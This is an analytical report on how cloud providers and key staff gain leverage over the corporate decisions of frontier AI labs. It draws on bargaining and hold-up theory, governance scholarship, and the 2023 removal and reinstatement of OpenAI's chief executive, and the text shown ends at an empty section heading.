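# How cloud providers and key staff influence the corporate decisions of frontier AI labs

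## What labs need from cloud providers and staff

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It needs compute, the computing capacity used to train models and run them for customers, and it rents most of this from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own very large data centres. It also needs its key staff, the founders, executives, researchers and engineers it could not quickly replace. Cloud providers and key staff often own shares in the lab, and either group could stop supplying the compute or work the lab needs. Regulators, legal scholars and investors have asked how much influence this gives providers and staff over a lab's corporate decisions, such as whom it appoints, where it buys compute and what legal form it takes. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

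### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation with no shareholders, whose directors must serve its stated purpose. Donations fell far short of the cost of training, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion and later added more than $12 billion. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, although by late 2026 it held only about 22.5% of the shares, compared with 23% for Microsoft and 54% for employees and other investors. Those other investors include the Japanese investment group SoftBank with 13%, the chip maker Nvidia with 4% and Amazon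 with 6%, according to a rough estimate in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) that assumes Amazon invests all of the $50 billion it has promised. OpenAI remains private and has postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That day, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board, while the seven co-founders hold a special share that gives them a majority of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document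 a company files before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

A public benefit corporation is an ordinary for-profit company except that, under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. Directors can therefore turn down a profitable course without breaching their duty, but little compels them to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that judges defer to directors on how to strike the balance and that the people affected cannot sue. The legal form also doesn't give a lab any compute, so a board that lawfully refuses its largest supplier still has to find chips elsewhere.

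### Why labs rent

In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year earlier, these costs were about twice its revenue.

A company with bills like these has a reason to own its machines, but building takes years. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection on the scale of a small city's, cooling plant, and chips ordered long in advance, and the owner must pay for most of this before earning anything from it. A cloud provider already has sites and orders in progress, can fund more from its other businesses, and can rent the capacity to someone else if one customer's plans change. A lab has none of these advantages. It also forecasts its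 own needs badly, and new construction takes too long to meet unexpected demand. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for capacity after unexpected demand for two of its products.

Few sellers can meet orders of this size. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes about $300 billion each to Oracle and Microsoft and $248 billion to Amazon, together more than half the total. The market-news tracker counts every signed contract at its maximum value, which the buyer may never reach in some cases. More accurate figures would probably still show most of the money going to a few suppliers. Buyers are concentrated too, and all of Oracle's share comes from OpenAI.

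Labs have begun to seek arrangements closer to owning their infrastructure. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate, a venture with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres, and Anthropic leases equipment directly from the chip company Broadcom. But Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent as interest-bearing notes, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The deal makes Anthropic slightly less dependent on cloud providers but much more dependent on Broadcom, a new supplier that is also its creditor.

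### Why changing provider is slow

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which is easier to move to another company's data centre than the software around it. During training, many thousands of chips work on one model, each holding a slice of it and constantly exchanging results with the others. Engineers choose how to slice the model according to the memory of each chip and the speed of the links between chips, and they write the innermost routines for one make of chip. Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each come with their own programming tools. A lab that switches to another make therefore has to rewrite those routines and slice the model differently. It also has to check that the new version learns as the old one did, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and a small discrepancy can ruin a training run weeks later.

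Moving a finished product to new chips is less delicate because its model is no longer being trained. The move can still raise costs. If the serving software runs at half the speed on the new chips, each answer needs twice the machine time. Labs publish little about how long such moves take. Moving a large training system probably takes months, but this is only a guess.

Contracts also slow a lab's move to another provider. The main official study is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States. In presenting it, the FTC warned that the partnerships could raise "contractual and technical switching costs" and make it harder for a lab to use several providers at once. Anthropic's contracts show how such costs arise. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum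 sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and Zinner notes that it can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to repair it. A lab that moved its work elsewhere early under such terms would have to pay both the old provider and the new one.

Anthropic has nonetheless done more than most to keep its choices open. It buys TPU capacity from Google, Nvidia-based capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and further capacity from Amazon. It has therefore already done much of the engineering needed to use different chips, and can shift some work between suppliers when one has spare capacity. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* quotes a cloud provider's employee, from the documents behind the FTC study, complaining that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". (GPUs are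 the processors most labs train on.) In a shortage, a lab's outside option, meaning what it would get if the relationship with its provider ended, is therefore worse than its list of suppliers suggests.

### Why a few hundred people matter

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026. The number who can design its largest training runs and work out why one failed is not public, but may be a few hundred. Much of what they know is not written down, such as which settings matter at full scale and which published ideas the lab tried and quietly dropped. Only a handful of companies have ever trained models of this size, so few people have experience doing it. A lab that hires anyone else cannot expect the same results within a month, whatever salary it offers. If the people who plan the experiments leave, the lab must keep paying for computing power that it can use less well without them.

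These employees also have unusually good alternatives. The risk of unemployment normally discourages workers from threatening to resign, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this restraint barely applies to AI developers, whose job market was booming when the chapter appeared in 2025. California, where both labs have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Some employees leave to start competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and, more recently, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

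Labs' dependence on staff may weaken. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If so, the typical engineer is easier to replace than in 2023. But the few people who decide what the models should work on could become harder to replace, and the lab would depend even more on compute, because the models that do the engineers' work run on rented chips.

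### Several roles at once

Google rents chips to Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. It also resells Claude to its own cloud customers, keeping a fee, and competes with Claude by selling its Gemini models to many of the same businesses. Amazon has the same four roles, with its Nova models as the competing product. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that these arrangements give the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

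When a cloud provider is also a lab's competitor, reseller and shareholder, it is hard to tell what it wants from the lab. If Google delivered chips to Anthropic late, Gemini might gain some customers, but Google would lose rental income and resale fees, and its stake in Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the offer price, would fall in value. The stake gives Google a reason to press for decisions that raise Anthropic's profits and to avoid doing the company serious harm. Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", which seems fair.

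Staff are often both workers and shareholders. Labs pay partly in equity because young companies rarely have enough cash to match what scarce people can command, and the equity can grow in value very fast. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in the year or so before a February 2024 deal that let employees sell shares. The Harvard Law Review chapter calls an employee or supplier who both provides something essential and holds a large stake in future profits a "superstakeholder". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but a superstakeholder can also bring the company to a halt, though doing so would reduce the value of their own shares.

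### Channels of influence

Votes and board seats are the most visible channel of influence, but often the one that gives cloud providers the least influence. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot vote any of those shares. Microsoft owns 23% of OpenAI but cannot choose its directors, because the foundation does that.

Investors influence labs more through contract rights than through threats, because they can attach conditions to money they have not yet paid. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions that include revenue targets, and may defer part of it if Anthropic misses those targets. Amazon will pay its promised $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Both arrangements, which Zinner describes, reward Anthropic for growing quickly and taking more compute, though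 neither gives the investor a say in what Anthropic builds. Managers who need the money will keep those targets in mind.

Cloud providers can also influence labs by withholding computing power or capital. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. A complete cut-off would usually breach the contract and lose the provider a huge customer, so it is more plausible that a provider would deliver capacity more slowly, move the lab down the queue, or be reluctant to expand. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Providers can also withhold some capital by not investing in the next funding round.

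Staff hold most of the power to leave, though suppliers sometimes have it too. After initial periods that end in early 2027, either SpaceXAI or Anthropic can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice. A cloud provider's executives can decide to leave by themselves, whereas staff have to coordinate. One researcher's resignation rarely changes a board's mind, and a collective threat works only if several hundred people believe that the others will leave too.

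### Leverage, influence and control

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because you can withhold something it needs. Its strength depends on each side's alternatives, which change with the market. A provider has more leverage when chips are short, and a lab has more when several providers are competing to sign it. Influence is an actual effect on a decision, and it can exist without leverage, as when a supplier's engineer persuades a lab with a good argument. Control is the power to make the decision, or to appoint and remove the people who make it. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has control of OpenAI. A party with control can still yield to another's leverage. The nonprofit's board had control in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but it took him back five days later.

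Pressure counts as influence here only if it changed a decision, which is a demanding test. Google invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy a great deal of compute from Google, but the sequence alone proves little, because Anthropic was short of compute and would have bought it from somebody. Google's investment influenced the deal only if the terms differed from those Anthropic would have agreed with a supplier that owned no shares in it. Evidence of such a difference might be an earlier plan that the lab dropped after an objection, or a clause that a lab with better alternatives refused.

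Influence is harder to attribute when several parties push the same way. If staff threaten to leave and a cloud provider offers to hire them, the board may back down only because both happened, and there is then no sensible way to divide the credit. Pressure that a lab anticipates is the hardest to attribute. An executive who knows that the largest supplier would object to a plan may never put it to the board. The supplier has then changed the outcome without saying anything, and there will be no record of its influence in minutes, contracts or resignation letters.

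## What economic and legal theory predicts

### Hold-up

Hold-up means demanding better terms once the other side has made investments it cannot move elsewhere. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 just covers what the owner spent on it. If the owner moved the press, it would earn only $1,000 a day, though a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use it where it stands. The first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better offer than the second publisher's. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi rent", the part of an asset's earnings that depends on keeping one particular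 customer.

The owner of the press can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper has to come out on time, so the owner can invent breakdowns or threaten to take the press away. Taking it away would breach the contract, and a court might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues point out that the threat is still credible because even a short interruption would cost the publisher a lot of money. A lab with a sound contract has the same problem if its cloud provider can disrupt a training run before a court can stop it.

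The danger remains even when providers compete for the contract. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "ex post small numbers opportunism" to describe how a buyer may have many possible partners before a deal and very few after it. A lab can invite bids from several cloud providers, but once its engineers have written their training software for one make of chip, only companies that rent out that chip can serve the lab without a costly rewrite.

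Providers also run a risk, which is greater when they would struggle to find another customer. Klein and colleagues contrast oil pipelines, which serve particular fields and refineries, with tankers, which any oil company can use. They therefore expected oil companies to own pipelines jointly but to hire tankers. During a shortage, a data centre full of popular chips is like a tanker, because other customers would quickly take the space. In a glut it is more like a pipeline, especially if the provider built it to one lab's design. A provider can protect itself with a purchase commitment, in which the lab promises to buy a set amount of compute over several years. Anthropic has given such commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

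Firms can avoid hold-up by owning the specialised asset, or rely on long contracts and each side's wish for future business. Klein and colleagues predicted that firms would be more likely to own assets that were more specialised. They observed that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not, because printing a book is less urgent and can be done anywhere in the country. Firms that fear hold-up may also keep spare capacity they would not otherwise need.

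The best-known example is General Motors' takeover of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies, in 1926. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) used the case again to defend and develop the theory. Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist had inspired the 1978 paper, later studied the history and concluded that Fisher Body had not held up General Motors. Economists have disagreed about this case for decades, so hold-up will be hard to recognise in a cloud contract that is still partly secret.

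### Dividing the gains

How much better terms can a party demand? A common assumption, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, is that each side gets its outside option plus half the remaining surplus. If a partnership is worth V, the provider's outside option is a and the lab's is b, then:

Provider's share = a + (V − a − b) / 2

Lab's share = b + (V − a − b) / 2

In an invented example, a partnership between a cloud provider and a lab is worth 100. The provider could get 10 without the lab, and the lab could get 20 without the provider, so the partnership creates a surplus of 70. Each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, which gives the lab 55. If the lab adapts its software to run on other clouds, its outside option might rise to 60. The surplus would then shrink to 30, and the lab would get 75.

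| Situation | Provider's outside option | Lab's outside option | Surplus | Provider's share | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab can use few other clouds | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Lab can use many other clouds | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Few other clouds, chips are short | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |

The partnership is worth 100 in every row. The lab gains the extra 20 by being able to move work to another cloud, whether or not it does so. In the third row, a chip shortage has given the provider other eager customers, so the lab loses 10 although nothing about the lab has changed. If the two outside options add up to more than 100, the parties do better without the partnership.

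Hold-up reverses the same example, with the lab's outside option falling after it signs. Suppose the lab signs when its outside option is 60, expecting a share of 75, and then spends a year fitting its software to the provider's chips, which lowers its outside option to 20. If the provider can reopen the terms, the lab's share drops to 55. A lab that expected this would pay up to 20 to keep a second cloud ready, even if it never used it.

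The equal split is only an assumption, and a party that urgently needs cash may accept less than half. Outside options also work differently in some models that build on Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, where they matter only if they beat what a party would get by continuing to bargain. Two equally patient parties would then split the 100 evenly if the lab's alternative was worth 20, but the lab would get 60 if its alternative was worth 60. A weak second supplier would gain the lab nothing in these models. Which model fits better probably depends on whether the lab can use the other cloud while negotiating with the first.

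### Dependence and access

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory, which holds that an organisation tends to meet the demands of whoever supplies what it needs to survive. It depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and substitutes are scarce. Compute meets all three conditions in a shortage. Skilled staff are as important and as scarce, but no single person decides where they all work.

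Two organisations can depend heavily on each other without either having much more power. In the first row of the table, each would lose 35 by leaving, and their outside options differ by only 10. When the lab can use many other clouds, each would lose only 15, but their outside options differ by 50. Heavy mutual dependence gives both sides a reason to merge or buy shares in each other. An imbalance makes such deals harder, because the stronger side has less reason to give up its advantage. A cloud provider's investment in a lab may therefore be a sign that the provider needs the lab, and does not by itself show that the provider dominates it.

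Ownership is a poor guide to power when the scarce resource is a person. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors worried about the agency's direction and tried to curb his pay. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors still owned the agency but had lost a sizeable part of its business. Saatchi's power came partly from his own talent and partly from colleagues and clients who were used to working with him and would have done worse without him.

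An earlier paper, *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), argues that a firm can give people power by letting them work with a critical resource. Employees gain this power only if they learn to use the resource well, whereas an owner has power regardless and may have less reason to specialise. In a lab, the critical resource might be the largest training runs and the unpublished results of earlier ones. The board cannot easily take back what employees learn from these by changing their job titles.

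Rajan and Zingales thought cheaper finance had shifted power towards such employees, because a team that could raise money outside could leave and buy the same equipment. They cite a finding that 71% of the firms on a list of young, fast-growing American companies had founders who exploited an opportunity from their previous employer. AI complicates the argument because the equipment has become scarce again. A team that leaves a lab needs chips as well as money, and often has to get them from one of the same few cloud providers. A provider can therefore strengthen or weaken departing staff's bargaining position against the lab by offering or refusing them compute.

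Rajan and Zingales recommend shares that employees come to own (vest) only after some years, because staff who leave early then lose part of their pay. Shares can also keep staff together by making them expect success, since each person's shares are worth more if everyone stays. Rajan and Zingales warn that this effect is fragile, because if a mistake makes people doubt the company, its shares lose value and staff have less reason to stay, which can increase the doubt.

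### Exit, voice and leaving together

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways members can respond to an organisation's decline. They can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But if leaving is very easy, the most demanding members go first and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by delaying exit long enough for voice to work. Unvested shares also delay exit, though they may make staff less willing to criticise a company whose value they want to protect. A large cloud provider with a stake in the lab usually has good reason to try voice first, because leaving would mean losing a customer and part of its investment.

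Staff have strong bargaining power if they can act together at the right moment. Klein and colleagues describe a peach orchard whose owner has already spent $300,000 on a crop worth $400,000. Harvesting and transport would normally cost $50,000. The pickers unionize and demand $390,000 to pick the ripe fruit. After paying $5,000 for transport, the owner would keep only $5,000, which is still better than letting the fruit rot. The union can do this only if it can keep other pickers out, and only once, because the owner will not invest in another crop on those terms. Researchers in the middle of a costly training run have a similar advantage, and they don't need a union rule to keep replacements out.

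Staff have to coordinate to put pressure on a board. Suppose they object to a decision that the board will change only if they are about to leave. For one researcher, staying at the lab is worth 6 if most colleagues also stay, while leaving with only a few others is worth 4, because she would lose unvested shares and have to find a new team. If nearly everyone leaves, going with them is worth 8 and staying behind is worth 2. She should therefore do whatever she expects most of the others to do. Even if all the staff would be happier leaving together, nobody wants to be among the first to go, so the board may reasonably doubt that they will leave.

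An offer from one employer to hire them all changes this. The researcher no longer has to look for a job, and she can expect the new employer to supply the compute for her work. If the offer raises the value of leaving with a few colleagues from 4 to 7, leaving is better than staying whatever the others do, so the board has to take the threat seriously. If a reversal by the board is worth 10 to the researcher, she still prefers that to leaving, so a successful threat may end with nobody changing jobs. Microsoft made an offer of this kind to OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

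Few companies could credibly offer jobs to hundreds of a lab's staff, since they would need to pay them well and have a great deal of spare compute. A public letter shows staff how many colleagues agree, but signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The number of signatures is therefore an upper estimate of how many would leave, unless some who would leave are afraid to sign.

### Amoral drift

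Lawyers have used these ideas to ask whether a company with a social mission can keep it. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) start from Milton Friedman's argument that companies should make money and leave social problems to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charitable gifts, which shareholders can make themselves, but disagree when a company cannot separate the profit from the harm. In their example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass killings may do more good by stopping the company's sales of high-capacity ammunition magazines than by spending the profits on gun control.

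In their model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clean policy earns 100 and does no damage, while the dirty one earns 120 and does damage of 50 to other people. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (counting it in full). A shareholder votes for the clean policy if 100 is greater than 120 − 50λ, which means λ is above 0.4. But people in the model count the damage only when they feel responsible for the decision, so someone who would vote for the clean policy will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company if somebody else chose its policy.

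*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how, in this theory, a takeover bidder exploits this difference. Someone who plans to run the company the dirty way can offer more for its shares. A small shareholder knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the dirty policy before a bidder appears. Some do so without any bidder, because they wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, the gradual loss of a company's social aims under pressure for profit. It can happen even if most shareholders would have voted against it.

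A founder who wants to prevent this can write the aim into the charter, create shares with extra votes, or give control to a board modelled on a charitable foundation's. Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave shareholders less power over the board, because they assumed investors would be the main threat to the mission.

### Superstakeholders and the proposed remedies

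The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the labs protected themselves against shareholders but not against superstakeholders, such as key staff and cloud providers. Rules that shield directors from shareholder votes and lawsuits give no protection against a superstakeholder who threatens to leave. Ordinary employees and suppliers tend to prefer caution, because they go unpaid if the company fails and get nothing extra if it does very well. They can therefore restrain shareholders. Superstakeholders own shares too, so they gain from risky but profitable plans much as investors do. A young company cannot easily avoid this by borrowing to pay them in cash instead of shares, because banks are reluctant to lend to it.

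The weakest part of this argument is the link between owning shares and wanting less safety. A serious accident could destroy the value of the shares, and a researcher may have joined because of the mission. Shares give staff a reason to care about the company's value, but not necessarily to support every faster launch. The chapter describes its explanation of events at OpenAI as speculative.

It also describes young private companies, but Anthropic has since listed its shares. A listed company can raise cash more easily and so has less need to pay in equity, but it also gains the dispersed shareholders whom Hart and Zingales worried about. A hostile takeover of Anthropic is still unlikely while its founders hold most of the votes on such matters.

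One of the chapter's remedies is to link pay to safety. The number of shares staff received would depend on the company's record, usually over three years. They would get more if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. The chapter notes that safety is hard to measure, which gives whoever measures it great influence over everyone's pay. A board that is itself drifting could set easy targets, so the chapter favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also notes that while biased output or a copyright violation may come to light quickly, some dangers might not appear for decades, and few recruits would wait that long for their shares.

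The other remedy is special debt, which would let a lab pay staff and suppliers in cash. A company that issues a corporate social responsibility bond repays the lender only if it misses its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. In both cases, existing shareholders lose out if the company drifts from its mission, because they must either fund the repayment or own a smaller part of the company. Neither solves the measurement problem, because somebody must still decide whether the company has kept its promise.

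The chapter's main concern is that too few people would buy such debt, because lenders would have to accept poor returns precisely when the company behaved well. Charitable lenders seem unlikely to cover much of a large lab's compute bill on those terms. The chapter also acknowledges that sceptical staff and investors can choose a less scrupulous competitor, and concludes that society should not rely on private arrangements if the danger is serious.

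### Boards that do too little or too much

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, agrees that formal control can be misleading but includes ordinary investors and founders among the people with informal power. Venture capitalists usually invest in several rounds. A company needs the next round more as its cash runs out, and a refusal by an existing investor makes others suspicious. Technology companies can supply both money and compute. A founder may have irreplaceable knowledge and reputation, so their resignation would leave investors with a company of little value.

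Weiss shows how this could affect a director who sincerely wants what is best for society. A startup has a product that would bring society a net benefit of 5, or 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately. Without the funding, the company would close and society would get nothing, so the director releases the product without the feature, and society loses 10 compared with what would have happened without the threat. If the product without the feature would instead do net harm of 5, the director lets the company close, and society loses the benefit of 5 that the product would have brought with the feature. If it would do net harm of 15, it would not be worth releasing even with the feature, so the threat makes no difference.

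The example shows that directors can give way without acting in bad faith. It assumes that the investor would carry out the threat to close the company, even though that would destroy the investor's own stake. A lab with several possible funders could refuse and look for money elsewhere. The model therefore fits a young company that is almost out of cash better than it fits today's OpenAI or Anthropic. Directors who would accept no risk could resist this pressure, but Weiss thinks they would also block products that do more good than harm.

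Weiss sees a similar weakness in limits on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025. A cloud provider that cannot earn more from its shares may still earn a lot by selling compute to the lab, or may want early access to its technology. The limit could even make owners less willing to spend money now to protect the company's value later, since they would gain less from doing so. Weiss adds that independent directors may know too little about the technology to recognise a danger. In a summary published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), he suggests that some of these structures may be better understood as publicity.

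All these arguments suggest that directors who are supposed to protect the mission will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept this but think such directors may also do too much. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can overrule investors. Nobody can reward the directors for success, since benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, and investors cannot remove them for failure. The directors may therefore harm both investors and the mission.

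Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission. The arrangement worked without public conflict for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever, which still controlled operations, then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted, at considerable cost to Unilever. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so he may know that dispute unusually well, but he is also a less detached observer.

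Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board failed to remove Altman and researchers known for their concern about safety later left to start rival companies. This part of the comparison is less convincing. The researchers left over a longer period and might have gone anyway. Unilever also defeated the Ben & Jerry's board by using powers it had kept under their agreement, whereas OpenAI's board had full legal control and gave way to people who could leave or take their business elsewhere. Fried and Reiter expect the memory of this to restrain OpenAI's current directors, because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company.

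Anthropic's structure has a safeguard against directors who do too much. As Fried and Reiter described it in May 2026, before the listing, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. This "kill switch", as they call it, makes a damaging conflict less likely, but fear of it may lead trustees to do too little. Fried and Reiter also doubt that careful directors at one or two labs would help society much, since competitors could take up the projects those directors refused.

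Both kinds of failure may arise because directors have legal control but little leverage. Directors who judge their position correctly will give way quietly, and nobody outside will notice, while those who overestimate it will act, meet resistance and retreat in public. The Harvard chapter suggests that OpenAI's board misread the power of its staff and of Microsoft in this way. A dramatic reversal is therefore better evidence that directors misjudged their leverage than that labs seldom give way, since outsiders don't see the quiet concessions.

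### Which predictions can be tested

The bargaining model predicts that a lab will get better terms after it gains access to other clouds, and worse terms when chips become scarce. Researchers could check this by comparing successive contracts between the same lab and provider. They would need to see all the terms, because a provider might give up exclusive rights in return for a larger purchase commitment or more shares. They would also need to rule out other causes, such as a sudden rise in the lab's revenue. Researchers can't yet test the exact split of gains that the model predicts, because nobody outside the companies knows what either side would get elsewhere.

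Hold-up theory predicts that labs will spend money on second suppliers or on their own data centres. They have done both, but they would do the same if they needed more compute than one company could deliver. A better test would be whether a lab pays to keep its software working on a second make of chip while its main provider has plenty of capacity.

If the superstakeholder theory is right, employees with large unvested holdings should side with profit over safety more often than colleagues who have little equity or have already sold it. Comparing the same employees before and after a share sale would test this more reliably than comparing different employees, because people who care most about money may choose the jobs with the most equity. Weiss's argument implies that directors should concede more when the company is close to running out of cash. Fried and Reiter predict that few other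 companies will adopt boards that investors cannot remove, and a simple count in a few years would test this.

Theory cannot establish what the powerful parties want. The same bargaining formula applies whether a cloud provider uses its leverage to get higher prices, delay a rival product or insist on better security. A theory built around a few companies also cannot show how often such pressure succeeds. Weiss declines to judge his argument by the records of OpenAI and Anthropic, because two firms are too few to separate the effects of their legal structures from those of their founders, products and luck.

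## The failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had full legal power to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its cloud provider, which had offered them jobs. By the following Tuesday night, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

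Press accounts from 2023 relied heavily on unnamed insiders. Better evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping it do so. The case made private emails, text messages and sworn testimony public, and several of the people involved testified at the trial in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had influenced the board improperly. GeekWire pointed out that the exhibits are a partial record, because Musk's side selected them to support his claims.

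### Why the board acted

The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three members from outside the company were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on 1 October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures eventually produced one. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

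Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people he named. He knew of no attempt by the board to speak to them. In the deposition he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", a criticism that applies to his own memo.

Toner and McCauley both testified that nobody warned them before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was "used to the board not being very informed", but thought the company's procedures for such decisions were inadequate. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors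 about this release. In May 2024 Toner also accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, giving it inaccurate information about safety processes, and treating two executives in a way they described as "psychological abuse".

If these accusations are right, the directors had a good reason to act, because their job was to supervise the company on behalf of the public and they could not do it if the chief executive misled them. Testimony at the trial supported part of their account. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever had publicly regretted his role in 2023, but he still told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", Reuters reported.

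Other evidence weakens the directors' case. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", although OpenAI published no written report. Toner had also quarrelled with Altman over a paper she published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever recalled discussing with Altman whether she should leave the board. Even readers who sympathise with the directors may conclude that they prepared badly. Sutskever told the court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", as quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

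### From Friday to Tuesday

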